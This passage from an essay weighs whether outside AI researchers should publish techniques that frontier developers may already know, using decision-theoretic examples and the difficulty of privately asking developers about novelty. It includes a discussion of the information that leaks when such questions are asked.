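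Epoch AI, discussing an earlier version of the study, pointed out that it extrapolated from small experiments across five orders of magnitude of compute. The growing gap within the experiments is more certain. Gundlach and colleagues also found that a set of later refinements to the Transformer, including RoPE, made about the same difference at every size they tried. Judging by those refinements, an outsider's new refinement is more likely to be a small gain at every scale than a large one that appears only at the frontier.

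But a small experiment can't rule out the second possibility. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms might hurt small models but help large ones. The opposite also happens, as MiniMax found with hybrid attention. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could improve itself, has argued that researchers can extrapolate from small runs. Josephson replies that a "small" run at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of Nvidia H100 chips, far more than most independent researchers can get.

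Scale also makes it harder for an outsider to guess whether a result is new. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use versions of sparse and multi-query attention, though anyone who relied on the Chicago results for the 50-million-parameter model would have expected OpenAI to avoid both. Poor results at small scale are therefore weak evidence that developers have not adopted an idea, since they can afford the larger experiment that would show its value.

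### When developers miss things

The leading companies do not already know everything, though an outsider with so little to go on may assume they do. For example, OpenAI's scaling laws of 2020 were mistaken, and no one publicly corrected them until 2022. Later research, which Gundlach and colleagues summarise, traced the error to experiments on models that were too small, a parameter count that left some out, and a poorly chosen training schedule. Byrnes suggests that the error lasted so long because it cost little until training runs became huge, and because finding it meant paying for many large runs.

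Noam Shazeer of Google published multi-query attention in 2019. In his tests it cut the time needed to generate a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8, with a slight loss of quality and almost no effect on training speed. Sanderson and colleagues describe its adoption as slow at first, though Google's PaLM and other large models later used it. Josephson attributes the slow start to the early tests' use of small models, for which memory was not a major concern. But the evidence for slow adoption comes, as usual, from models whose designs are public, and a company could have been using the technique in others.

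Developers can also reject a good idea after a bad test. Researchers long thought that SGD, a simple training algorithm, was inherently worse for Transformers than the more elaborate Adam. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found only a very small difference between the two once SGD had the right settings. A company that tried SGD with the wrong settings would have dropped it and told anyone who asked that it already knew about SGD.

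Even insiders can overestimate what other companies know. OpenAI did so with o1, if what Buck heard is right. Its researchers were much better placed to judge than a doctoral student would be.

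## How much should the answer affect the decision to publish?

After weighing this evidence, an outside researcher with a new technique might think there is a 60% chance that frontier developers already have it. Whether she needs a better estimate depends on what she would do with it. In almost any case, some safety researchers would tell her to publish and at least one would tell her to keep quiet.

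### Publishing by default

The usual argument for publishing is that far more people work on making AI systems capable than on making them safe, so a shared insight adds proportionally more to safety research. One defender of openness supposes that capabilities researchers outnumber equally able safety researchers by ten to one. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities work full time, that work would speed up by about 10%, so the accidental help from safety papers should be much smaller. If safety researchers stopped publishing and their own field slowed by half, they would lose far more in safety progress than they prevented in capabilities progress.

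Leo Gao of OpenAI adds that ideas that help capabilities a lot are hard to come up with, and that an idea alone is worth little because the field has too many of them. Researchers want to know which ideas are correct, and they tend to ignore a new one until they see strong experimental results or a respected colleague endorses it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, considers "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard for a field that needs to grow. He would still ask whether a result directly helps capabilities researchers without helping anyone understand models. But he thinks most work that would be harmful to publish wasn't worth doing, so choosing what to work on matters more than deciding whether to publish it.

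Not everyone accepts that the side effects have been small. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits long study of attention with many fundamental improvements to models, though it counts informal, partly intuitive analysis as interpretability. Others don't see acceleration as purely harmful. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* favours sharing what models can and can't do despite the risk of speeding up progress. It tentatively suggests that better designs for language-model agents do more good than harm, but strongly advises against deliberately accelerating them for the sake of safety.

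These arguments hardly depend on what developers know. If safety papers have small side effects on average, an outsider can publish without finding out whether OpenAI found the same result first. The weakness of this reasoning is that it relies on an average. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan point out that most insights change very little while a few, such as the Transformer, change the whole field. A researcher who has published five minor results without doing harm has learned almost nothing about the risk of publishing a major one.

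### Degrees of circulation

Hobbhahn and Chan therefore reject a general rule. They would compare how much a result advances alignment with how much it could advance capabilities, and choose the audience accordingly. A private draft sent to a few trusted colleagues has the smallest audience. A post on a forum where many readers care about alignment reaches more people, a public preprint reaches academics, and a paper at a major conference reaches the widest and most mixed readership. The choice of venue doesn't reliably limit the audience, since a forum post can go viral.

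They consider foundational insights the riskiest, because these can lead to new architectures or training methods. Techniques for detecting what a network represents seem safer to them, and another example of a known finding seems safer still. When in doubt, they lean towards caution, because nobody can take back a published idea.

*Dual-Useness is a Ratio* also objects to sorting research into safety and capabilities. It discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and has made chatbots both better behaved and more useful. On this view, the method is plainly both safety and capabilities research, and the complaint against it is that it accelerated capabilities too much for the amount it improved alignment.

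What developers already know affects one side of such a comparison. If Google already uses a technique, a paper about it can't accelerate Google much, so the paper deserves a wider audience than it otherwise would. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* argues more generally that no piece of research is good or bad in itself, because its effect depends on the other research around it. Hobbhahn and Chan advise researchers who are unsure to ask someone more senior. A senior colleague has better judgement and has probably heard more about what the companies are doing.

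### Closing research that could advance the frontier

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the alignment of very advanced AI, wants interpretability researchers to stop publishing insofar as their understanding could significantly advance the capabilities frontier. When he wrote this, he guessed that the field wasn't close to such insights and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But if interpretability ever became good enough to make a real difference to safety, he expected it to produce serious capability improvements first. He would like researchers in different organisations to form a network, share their work freely within it and promise not to use it to advance the frontier.

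The developers' secrets matter more to this position than to any other. A technique that every leading company already uses can't advance the frontier directly, so Soares's reason for withholding it mostly disappears. An outsider applying his test is likely to withhold too much. Another researcher, agreeing with Gao, noted that the frontier is so far away, and so much of it is secret, that people outside the big companies naturally overestimate how new their insights are. People who are too frightened to test an idea may also keep believing in it when it doesn't work.

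### Withholding nearly everything

Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, argues that researchers should share nearly all ideas and results about AI only with trusted colleagues, or keep them to themselves if they have no safe way to share them. Leake thinks aligning a superintelligence is much harder than building one, and that far more people are trying to build one. A publication therefore has to help alignment more than it helps capabilities. Leake thinks that almost never happens, and that even a small net effect in the wrong direction counts against publishing. Leake later explained that the argument was partly meant for people who publish without weighing the consequences, or who overestimate the benefits.

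Leake argues that a developer's assurance that it already had the technique would tell us very little about whether to publish. People can know about an idea without giving it much attention, and a new paper may make them take it more seriously. Leake writes that if a ship has 85% sailed, nobody should help it to 87%. This argument is strongest when a developer has heard of a technique but hasn't tested it, and weak when the technique is already in production.

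### When the frontier already has the technique

Even then, publication has other effects, most obviously on developers behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) offers a way to gauge this effect. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Companies with so much less compute can try to invent better methods than the leaders, copy the leaders' methods, or distil the leaders' models. Epoch judges each approach by whether it helps them more than it helps the leaders, since equal gains would leave a tenfold gap in compute just as large.

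A publication that teaches the leaders nothing passes this test, but it may be the kind that most helps followers catch up. Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's compute and a secret method that doubles what it gets from each chip, which makes its effective lead twentyfold. If an outsider finds the same method and publishes it, the follower can use it too, and the lead falls to tenfold. If the method had been new to both companies, both would have become twice as efficient and the lead would have stayed tenfold.

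It is less clear how much followers gain in practice. They already learn about methods through gossip, from researchers who change jobs, and by working backwards from public information. Epoch also describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one developer's success shows the others that something is possible, so they put far more effort into reproducing it. One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the broad outline of the design had built RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80% on a standard measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and may have used about half as much compute.

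Reasoning models spread quickly too. Several developers produced their own within months of OpenAI's o1, and Epoch has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic needed only about two weeks. If competitors can reproduce a method from so little information, an outsider who withholds it protects less than she thinks. But in both cases someone had publicly shown that the method worked. When a company uses a technique secretly, its rivals get no such signal, and the outsider's paper might be their first evidence that it works. It would be weaker evidence than o1 was, because she usually can't test her technique at the scale of a frontier model.

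Epoch doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a follower that instantly understood a new method would have to train a new model with it, which might take three months, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still need to experiment despite what they learn from others. This suggests that an outsider's publication would do real but limited harm by helping followers. The harm would be larger if the technique came with working code and thorough tests, because these would replace some of the followers' experiments.

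A follower that has caught up in methods can also more easily overtake the leader with an invention of its own, as Epoch notes. The leaders learn from outsiders too, since the large companies read academic papers and hire academics. Suppose a leading developer already had something like H3 in 2022. It would have learned little from the H3 paper, but it might have learned a lot from a later improvement by someone who had read the paper. An outsider who asks only whether the frontier has her technique overlooks what other people will build on it.

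Publication also helps any leading company that still lacks the technique. This can do much more harm than helping followers, because a leading company has the compute to exploit the technique at once.

### The cost of secrecy

Withholding results can also do harm, mainly to safety research. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly chose to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* quotes someone at MIRI who later judged that "we were overly cautious with infosec" (protecting sensitive information). The concern had been that MIRI's way of thinking would reach OpenAI through other alignment researchers and speed up OpenAI's work. The same person concluded that MIRI hadn't had enough evidence for this and should have shared more.

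The essay argues that anyone who works out how to align a general intelligence will have to learn a good deal about how to build one. Researchers who avoid every topic with implications for capabilities will therefore avoid the promising topics too. They will also talk less freely with one another, and the people who build the most advanced systems will never see their work. The benefit is slower AI progress, but the essay considers the slowdown minor.

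Secrecy may do the most harm when a method improves through use. Critics of closed interpretability research compare its tools with PyTorch, a software library many researchers use to build neural networks. Thousands of users have improved PyTorch with small corrections and additions, which a private group couldn't have done. *On closed-door AI safety research* adds that when companies keep safety research to themselves, each needs its own team to do the same work, and one company may release a model that another's unpublished technique would have made safer.

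A long reply to the essay on MIRI defends withholding in particular cases. Suppose a researcher has an idea that, if true, others are bound to discover on the way to advanced AI. She can keep it to herself, go on thinking about it, and discuss the safety work that depends on it once someone else has published the idea. Little is lost if that happens soon. But if a developer discovers the idea and keeps it secret, she doesn't know that she can stop waiting, and the safety work stays private while the developer uses the idea.

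### A worked example

An example with invented numbers can show how these considerations fit together. It treats the frontier as a single actor that either has the technique or doesn't, and counts withholding as zero. Publishing brings 3 units of safety benefit and does 1 unit of harm through followers, whether or not the frontier already has the technique. If the technique is new to the frontier, publishing does a further 10 units of harm.

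So publishing is worth 3 − 1 = 2 if the frontier has the technique, and 3 − 1 − 10 = −8 if it doesn't. With a probability of 0.6 that the frontier has it, the expected value is

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−8) = −2

and the outsider should withhold. More generally, call the benefit B, the harm through followers F, the additional harm if the technique is new to the frontier H, and the probability that the frontier has it p. Publishing is better than withholding when

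B − F − (1 − p)H > 0, or p > 1 − (B − F)/H

With these numbers the threshold is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The outsider thinks it more likely than not that publishing would do no harm at the frontier, but she should still withhold the result, because the harm if she is wrong is much larger than the benefit if she is right.

Suppose she could find out for certain, and with no drawbacks, whether the frontier has the technique. With probability 0.6 she would learn that it does, and she would publish and gain 2. Otherwise she would withhold, as she would have done anyway. The perfect answer is therefore worth 0.6 × (3 − 1) = 1.2. She should give up no more than that to get it, and any real way of asking has drawbacks.

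The value of the answer changes with her starting estimate:

| Probability that the frontier has it | Expected value of publishing | Choice without an answer | Value of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −6 | Withhold | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | −2 | Withhold | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0 | Either | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 1 | Publish | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 2 | Publish | 0 |

Below the threshold, the answer is valuable because it may allow her to publish something she would have withheld. Above it, the answer may stop her from publishing by mistake. At 0.9, for example, there is a 10% chance that it saves her from a loss of 8. The answer is most valuable at the threshold, where she has no reason to prefer publishing or withholding.

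### When the answer is worth nothing

Even a perfect answer is useless to someone who would make the same decision whatever it was. She may already be certain what the frontier knows, but this can also happen when she has no idea. If she shares Leake's view and puts the harm through followers at 4 instead of 1, publishing is worth −1 if the frontier has the technique and −11 if it doesn't, so she withholds either way. If she instead agrees with those who think side effects are small, and puts the additional harm at the frontier at 1 instead of 10, publishing is worth 2 if the frontier has the technique and 1 if it doesn't, so she publishes either way.

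The answer can change her decision only if B is greater than F but less than F + H. The safety benefit has to outweigh the harm through followers, but not the combined harm through followers and at the frontier. The positions of Soares and of Hobbhahn and Chan allow for such cases, though most minor results wouldn't qualify because they couldn't do 10 units of harm to anyone.

Within the range, a perfect answer can lead people to the same decision even if they still disagree about how bad acceleration is. A colleague who puts the additional harm at 4 would have a threshold of 0.5. At a probability of 0.6 she would publish, while the outsider would withhold. Both would publish if they learned that the frontier had the technique, and withhold if they learned that it didn't.

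The answer is also worth less when the outsider has a good option between publishing and staying silent. Suppose she can send a private draft to a few trusted safety researchers, as Hobbhahn and Chan recommend, and that doing so brings half the safety benefit, 1.5, with no harm. She would do that even without an answer. Learning that the frontier had the technique would let her publish instead, for a value of 2, which is only 0.5 more. The perfect answer would therefore be worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 instead of 1.2. An independent researcher with no trusted colleagues doesn't have this option, so she has more to gain from an answer than someone with a good network. She is also less likely to know anyone at a frontier developer to ask.

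## What would a developer's confidential answer establish?

In confidential consultation, an outside researcher privately asks someone she knows at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, before she publishes, whether the company already knows or uses her technique. Even an honest yes would tell her less than she might hope, and she could not easily distinguish it from a false one.

### How outsiders ask now

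People mostly ask through acquaintances. According to Buck and Anders, the people Buck knows at frontier developers through AI safety want him to be well informed, but they usually tell him only what their employer would approve of. He learns things from them that aren't widely known, but not important commercial secrets. Buck and Anders say that other researchers volunteer what appear to be such secrets. This is awkward for someone with a result like H3, because her natural contacts are safety researchers, and a method that makes training cheaper is the kind of secret they would keep.

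Employees speak more freely about how their companies decide what to publish, which they can describe without revealing how a model was trained. *On closed-door AI safety research* draws on answers from several current and former staff. A prominent member of Anthropic's technical staff said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost, though it did not publish everything. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said approval had become steadily harder to get, especially for papers that raised a problem without offering a solution.

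Hobbhahn and Chan's advice to ask someone more senior is also informal. One contributor to their post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, complained that organisations had little infrastructure for talking to each other "under some level of security and trust". He suggested non-disclosure agreements based on honour if legal ones aren't practical.

No frontier developer appears to have published a procedure for answering outsiders' questions about novelty. Anthropic has a formal review for difficult publishing decisions, according to a statement quoted in *What organizations other than Conjecture have*, but that review covers Anthropic's own releases.

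The nearest thing to a written procedure comes from Conjecture, an AI alignment startup that labels its internal projects secret, private or public. Staff can make a private project public only if everyone on it agrees and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company approves. Conjecture was still recruiting these people when it posted the policy, and the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano were among its suggestions. Such advisers could judge whether a release looked dangerous, but they could not say what Google was already using.

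Conjecture's rules also suggest how little a careful company would tell an outsider. Its staff must not reveal that they use a technique for faster training, even one already in the literature, because that would draw attention to it. If asked directly, they should admit that they keep some things secret, but usually they should steer the conversation towards other work. When a stranger describes an idea close to a secret project, an employee may find out how far the stranger has got but may not discuss the idea. A frontier developer with similar rules would give much the same evasive reply whether or not it had the technique.

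Computer security has a more established route. Someone who finds a serious flaw in a program generally tells the developer before announcing it, so that engineers have time to fix it. In Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018), several experts recommended this practice as a model for other research. But an outsider with a new technique needs the company to give her information, not just receive it. She also has to decide whom to approach, and Partnership on AI's *Publication norms* points out that it is hard to find the right people without announcing that the technology exists.

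### Whether the person asked would know

Even someone willing to answer her honestly may not know what other teams at the company are doing. OpenAI's employees can access only projects for which they have clearance, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. While the company was developing o1, staff on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. "You either had everything or nothing," a person familiar with the rules told the newspaper, as quoted in Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. OpenAI has since refined the system, but in its *Update on safety and security practices* it said it was pursuing "expanded internal information segmentation".

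Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours the same approach. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that some secrets of training a model amount to a one-line equation, and that the best way to protect them is to limit how many people know each one. If everyone at a company of 1,000 people knew every secret, he said, the company would certainly have a leaker and a spy.

So an OpenAI employee without clearance for o1 could have said in early 2024, quite sincerely, that he knew of no work on reinforcement learning with chains of thought. A "no" from one employee is therefore weak evidence. In the earlier example, the outsider thought there was a 60% chance that the frontier had her technique. Suppose that if it does, the person she asks has a 50% chance of knowing. The probability that the frontier has the technique, given that he hasn't heard of it, is

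0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4) = 0.43

She would withhold the result at 43%, as she would have at 60%, so asking helps her only if the answer is yes. The probability of a yes is now 0.3 instead of 0.6. Publishing after a yes is worth 2, so asking is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, half the value of a perfect answer.

She could ask someone more senior, who is more likely to know. But a senior person also has more responsibility for the company's commercial interests, and she is less likely to have met him socially.

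### "We do something similar"

Suppose someone had described H3 to a Google engineer in 2022 as a way to improve the memory of state space models, and he had replied that Google was doing something similar. He could sincerely have meant either a hybrid of attention and an older state space model, to which H3 would have added little, or a memory-saving form of ordinary attention, in which case Google could have learned a lot from the paper.

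A more exact question would get a more useful answer, but it would also reveal more of the technique. Even if the company is working on exactly the same idea, the answer wouldn't show how far it has got. A commenter on Buck and Anders' post wrote that people inside a company may think about and work on an idea for years before the company knows whether it will succeed. So an employee could truthfully say "yes, we're working on that" even though a public demonstration that the idea works would be important news to the company.

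Overconfidence can also produce a mistaken yes. Another commenter suggested that employees who are sure their company has the secret to some capability may disregard outside research on it. Such an employee might hear the first half of a description and reply that the company solved the problem long ago.

A "no" can also go out of date. If Google lacks the technique in January, it may discover it by June, and an outsider who still relies on January's answer will withhold a result she could by then publish. A "yes" is more likely to stay true, because companies rarely lose a technique that works.

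### What companies know about one another

Her contact can speak only for his own employer. Buck and Anders write that employees, like outsiders, have to wait for news of other companies, although some companies are good at tracking rumours about their rivals. They recall that DeepSeek's V3 model was much better than most people expected, including most employees of American AI companies.

Buck heard that OpenAI assumed its rivals had o1's method. Suppose so, and suppose an outsider had discovered the method in the spring of 2024 and asked someone on the project, in confidence, whether it was new to the frontier. He might have told her, mistakenly but in good faith, that everyone already had it. She would have published, and her paper might have given OpenAI's competitors their first evidence that the method worked.

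The story is second-hand, and it doesn't fit well with the secrecy around o1, since a company has less reason to hide something it thinks its rivals have. Perhaps OpenAI thought its rivals had the general idea but not the details, or perhaps staff disagreed. But the mistake is easy to make. *We summarized the top info hazard articles* warns people handling dangerous information against the "typical mind fallacy", here the assumption that others already know what they know. An outsider would do better to ask "do you use this?" than "is this known?", because her contact directly knows only about his own company.

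### Two developers

The earlier example treated the frontier as a single actor. Now suppose it consists of two developers, X and Y, with these probabilities:

| Who has the technique | Probability | Value of publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.4 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Only X | 0.1 | 3 − 1 − 6 = −4 |
| Only Y | 0.1 | 3 − 1 − 6 = −4 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 3 − 1 − 10 = −8 |

The chance that at least one developer has the technique is still 0.6, the safety benefit is still 3, and the harm through followers is still 1. Publishing does 10 units of additional harm if both developers gain the technique from it, and 6 if only one does. If the outsider asks no one, they should withhold the technique, because the expected value of publishing is −3.2.

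She asks X, which answers honestly. X has the technique with probability 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. If it says yes, the probability that Y has it too is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which leaves a 0.2 chance that publication hands the technique to Y. Publishing is then worth 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.8, so she should go ahead. If X says no, she should withhold. Asking X is therefore worth

0.5 × (2 − 0.2 × 6) = 0.4

compared with 1.2 for a perfect answer when the frontier was a single actor.

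If X says yes, she can then ask Y, and publish only if Y also says yes. The probability that both have the technique is 0.4, so asking both questions is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The second question doubles the value, but she needs a contact at each company and has to trust both of them with her idea.

The value of asking only X depends on how closely the two companies' knowledge matches. In the next table each still has a 50% chance of having the technique, but the probability that Y has it if X does varies:

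| Probability that Y has it if X does | Value of publishing after X says yes | Value of asking X |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |

Below two-thirds, an honest yes from X isn't enough to justify publishing, so asking X is useful only if she can also ask Y.

People who follow these companies disagree about how much the companies' secrets overlap. Buck and Anders write that, as far as they know, relatively little has been widely known across frontier companies without being public. A commenter on their post has the impression that far more information flows between companies than from companies to open research. The two best-known cases also differ. If Buck and Anders are right about the Chinchilla scaling laws, a yes from one developer would have been a good guide to what the others knew. But a yes from OpenAI about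 reinforcement learning on chains of thought would have been misleading.

With more developers, a single answer is even weaker evidence that all of them know the result. If X has four rivals instead of one, and each independently has an 80% chance of also knowing what X knows, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or 41%. This is less of a problem for an obvious idea, because each company has probably found it on its own.

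### What a developer gains by lying

So far we have assumed that the company answers sincerely. Suppose instead that it cares only about its lead over its rivals, and knows that the outsider will publish if it says the technique is known and withhold her result if it says the technique is new or says nothing. Its best response then depends on whether it has the technique and on how much her question revealed.

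| The developer | Says "known" | Says "new" | Says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the technique | Rivals that lack it can read about it | Keeps its advantage | Keeps its advantage |
| Lacked it, but learned it from her question | Rivals can learn it too | Has it to itself | Has it to itself |
| Lacks it, and the question gave little away | Can read her paper, as can its rivals | Learns nothing more unless she explains | Learns nothing |

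A company that already has the technique, or has just learned it from the outside researcher, does best by saying "new" or keeping quiet, though in the second case "new" is true. A company has a clear motive to say "known" only if it lacks the technique and wants to read the paper, particularly if it is behind its rivals. If every company behaved this way, a reply of "known" would lead the researcher to publish when publication would do the most harm.

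The two lies do not cost her the same. Return to the single-actor example and suppose that a frontier that has the technique falsely says "new" half the time. She withholds some results that she could have published, and the value of asking falls from 1.2 to 0.6. She is still no worse off than if she had never asked. Now suppose instead that a frontier that lacks the technique falsely says "known" with probability m. The value of acting on the answer is

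0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × m × 8 = 1.2 − 3.2m

which is 0.88 if m is 0.1 and zero if m is 0.375. If such a company lies half the time and she trusts it, she would have been better off not asking.

She can seldom catch either lie. Suppose a company says "known", she publishes, and a year later it releases an open-weight model that uses her technique. Because she has published, she can't tell whether the company already had the technique or learned it from her paper. A false "new" is somewhat easier to expose, for instance if a former employee later describes work from before she asked. But that could take years, and the company could reply that the person she spoke to hadn't known about the work.

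A developer can withhold information without lying. When Dwarkesh Patel asked whether Anthropic's prospects depended on interpretability being useful for capabilities, Amodei said they did not. He added that such a benefit was possible in principle, and that the company "might, for various reasons, not choose to talk about it". If a developer routinely declines to discuss such things, she learns nothing when it declines to answer her question, and her estimate stays at 60%.

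### Why an answer might be honest anyway

Companies also have a reputational reason not to lie to outside researchers, because AI safety is a small field. Conjecture relies on this when it shares secrets with other organisations. Its policy says that leaking an agreed secret permanently damages the leaker's reputation, and that this threat seems to be enough for now. The threat is probably less effective against false answers about novelty because, unlike a leak, a false claim that a result is already known usually doesn't come to light.

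Repeated dealings help more, because a developer that wants outsiders to bring it their results early loses out if they stop coming. If ten researchers consult the same company over several years and compare notes, they may notice that it told all of them their techniques were already known, or that it called one technique new shortly before a former employee described using it there. But this discourages lying more than it encourages answering, since nobody can accuse the company of dishonesty for saying nothing.

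The best reason to expect honesty is that the person an outside researcher asks may share her goal. A safety researcher at Anthropic who also worries about speeding up the frontier would not want to trick her into publishing. People disagree about how independently such a person can act. In the comments on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, one participant said he had had more success predicting behaviour from the incentives of a whole organisation than from those of a team. He guessed that Anthropic's interpretability researchers felt real pressure to produce work that helped with capabilities. Another participant thought they probably chose their research directions with almost full autonomy.

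Both could be right, and we still wouldn't know whether the researcher would answer. Someone can be free to choose her own projects and still not be allowed to reveal how her employer trains its models. The safety staff Buck knows seem to be in this position, since they want to help him but won't violate their employer's trust. They probably wouldn't deceive an outsider, but they probably wouldn't say "yes, we use it, and nobody else knows" either, even if it were true.

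Someone at the developer might only give advice, such as "I'd go ahead and publish". That advice depends on both what she knows about her company and how bad she thinks acceleration is. If she worries less about acceleration than the outsider does, the outsider could mistake her tolerance of risk for inside knowledge.

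## What can leak when an outsider asks?

When an outside researcher asks a developer about her technique, information can leak in three ways. The developer may learn the technique from her question (a leak of the idea). She may learn a company secret from the reply, or from a refusal to reply (a leak of the answer). Other people may later work out what she heard from what she publishes or withholds (a leak through conduct).

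### The disclosure paradox

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, by the economist Kenneth Arrow (1962), explains why leaking the idea is so hard to avoid. The disclosure paradox is that a buyer can't tell what information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". Someone who offers a factory a better way to harden steel must either explain the method and risk losing the sale, or ask the factory to pay for something it can't inspect.

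A question about novelty has the same problem. A Google engineer can't say whether a layer like H3 is new to the company until the outsider has described it well enough to distinguish it from older state space models, and by then Google has the idea. Arrow noted that a buyer who can't inspect an item may go by the average value of similar items in the past. The engineer could likewise reply that most ideas about state space models turn out to be old, but the outsider could have made that guess herself.

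*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) puts the paradox into a simple model. Suppose an invention is worth 0.8 if a buyer invests in it and 0.4 if the seller develops it alone. If she revealed three quarters of it, worth 0.6 to the buyer, and asked for 0.4 in return, he would gain 0.2 by paying and 0.6 by using what he had seen without paying. She would then have only the quarter she kept back, worth 0.1 to her. She foresees this, so she reveals nothing and settles for 0.4. As evidence that this happens in practice, the paper cites a study of 1,600 start-ups, many of which never formed a relationship with an investor because their founders feared imitation.

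Unlike this seller, who wants to be paid, the outsider wants to keep her technique from Google altogether. A court could compensate an inventor for most of the loss by ordering the buyer to pay, but no payment would undo the progress Google had made with the outsider's idea.

The leak does this harm only if the technique is new to the company she asks. If Google already has it, her description teaches Google little, except perhaps that someone outside has found it too. If Google doesn't have it, asking gives Google the technique, which is what she was trying to avoid. The leak matters less to someone who would otherwise have published, because Google would have read the paper anyway and asking gives it a head start of perhaps a few weeks.

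### How much a hint gives away

An outsider might try to protect herself by describing only part of the technique. Arrow's discussion of patents suggests why this may not be enough. In his example, tests show that a metal resists high heat. An inventor who then tests chemically related metals is using that discovery, even if he never uses the original metal. Similarly, if the outsider asks Google whether it has "found a way to make state space models recall earlier tokens", she has named a problem and implied that it has a solution. Google's researchers might then work out the rest themselves.

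According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard a rumour on 1 September 2026 that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. It then set a new internal model to work on all the problems still open. About 88 hours after the first AI agents started, they had a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's executives said the effort involved roughly 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

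The rumour was inaccurate. OpenAI later realised that it concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, who had solved a related problem about the Euler equations. By OpenAI's own account, the rumour still influenced what it used its computing power on. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its public release. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took on Navier–Stokes after learning that the two were using a specific method on the related problem. OpenAI has denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American.

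A rumour about a training method would probably be harder to act on than one about a Millennium problem. The Millennium problems have exact public statements, and software can check a proof, but a company that heard about a training method would have to guess which method was meant and then pay for experiments. OpenAI also gives a sudden improvement in its model as a reason for starting when it did.

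OpenAI added that it thought it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but it couldn't rule it out. So an outside researcher who uses a developer's chatbot to draft her paper or fix her code may disclose part of her technique before she asks anyone about it, depending on how the company uses such data.

### When asking still pays

The cost of leaking the idea depends on how likely the developer is to use it. In the example with two developers, X and Y, an honest answer from X was worth 0.4 to the outsider. There is a 0.5 chance that X lacks the technique. Let p be the probability that X, if it lacks the technique, goes on to use what it learned from her question. If one developer gains the technique, the harm is 6 units, so the expected cost of asking is

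0.5 × 6 × p = 3p

She should ask only if 3p is less than 0.4, which means p must be below about 13%.

If the frontier is a single actor, an honest answer is worth 1.2. The chance that the frontier lacks the technique is 0.4, and leaking it would then do harm of 10. If p is the chance that asking leaks the technique, the expected harm is 4p, so asking is worthwhile if p is below 30%.

She could also ask both X and Y, and publish only if both say they have the technique. If she asks Y only after X says yes, the second question adds little risk, because the chance that X has the technique and Y lacks it is 0.1. The expected loss rises by 0.1 × 6 × p, to 3.6p. If she asks both at once, she may give the technique to two companies that lacked it.

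| Whom she asks | Value of honest answers | Cost of the leak | Asking pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single-actor frontier | 1.2 | 4p | 30% |
| Only X | 0.4 | 3p | 13% |
| X, then Y if X says yes | 0.8 | 3.6p | 22% |
| X and Y at the same time | 0.8 | 6p − 0.8p² | 14% |

The last row assumes that each company decides independently whether to use the idea. Apart from the risk that Y learns what X said, the outsider is better off asking one company at a time and stopping at the first no.

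Some of these limits are too high. When the person she asked at a single-actor frontier had only a 50% chance of knowing about the technique, asking was worth 0.6, so the limit falls from 30% to 15%. When she could send a private draft to trusted colleagues instead, a perfect answer was worth only 0.3, so the limit falls to 7.5%.

Nobody has measured p. If Leo Gao is right that researchers ignore most new ideas until they see strong evidence, p may be small for a rough sketch. It would be higher for something like H3, with trained models and fast code. So the outsider takes the biggest risk when she asks about her best-tested results, which could also do the most harm.

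Her contact can lower p by keeping the idea to himself, but then he can't ask his colleagues whether they already have it. Suppose that without asking anyone, he has a 50% chance of knowing about a technique the company has, and p is 5%. With a single-actor frontier, consulting him is worth 0.6 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.4. If he asks around, his chance of knowing might rise to 90% and p to 20%. Consulting him is then worth 1.08 − 0.8 = 0.28. In this case, he is more useful to her if he asks nobody, even though he is less likely to know.

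Even a discreet contact can't deliberately forget what an outside researcher tells him. A year later his team may face the same problem, and he may suggest her solution without remembering where he got it. He may also take the idea with him to a job at another company. Arrow lists the movement of staff between firms among the ways information spreads.

### What the reply gives away

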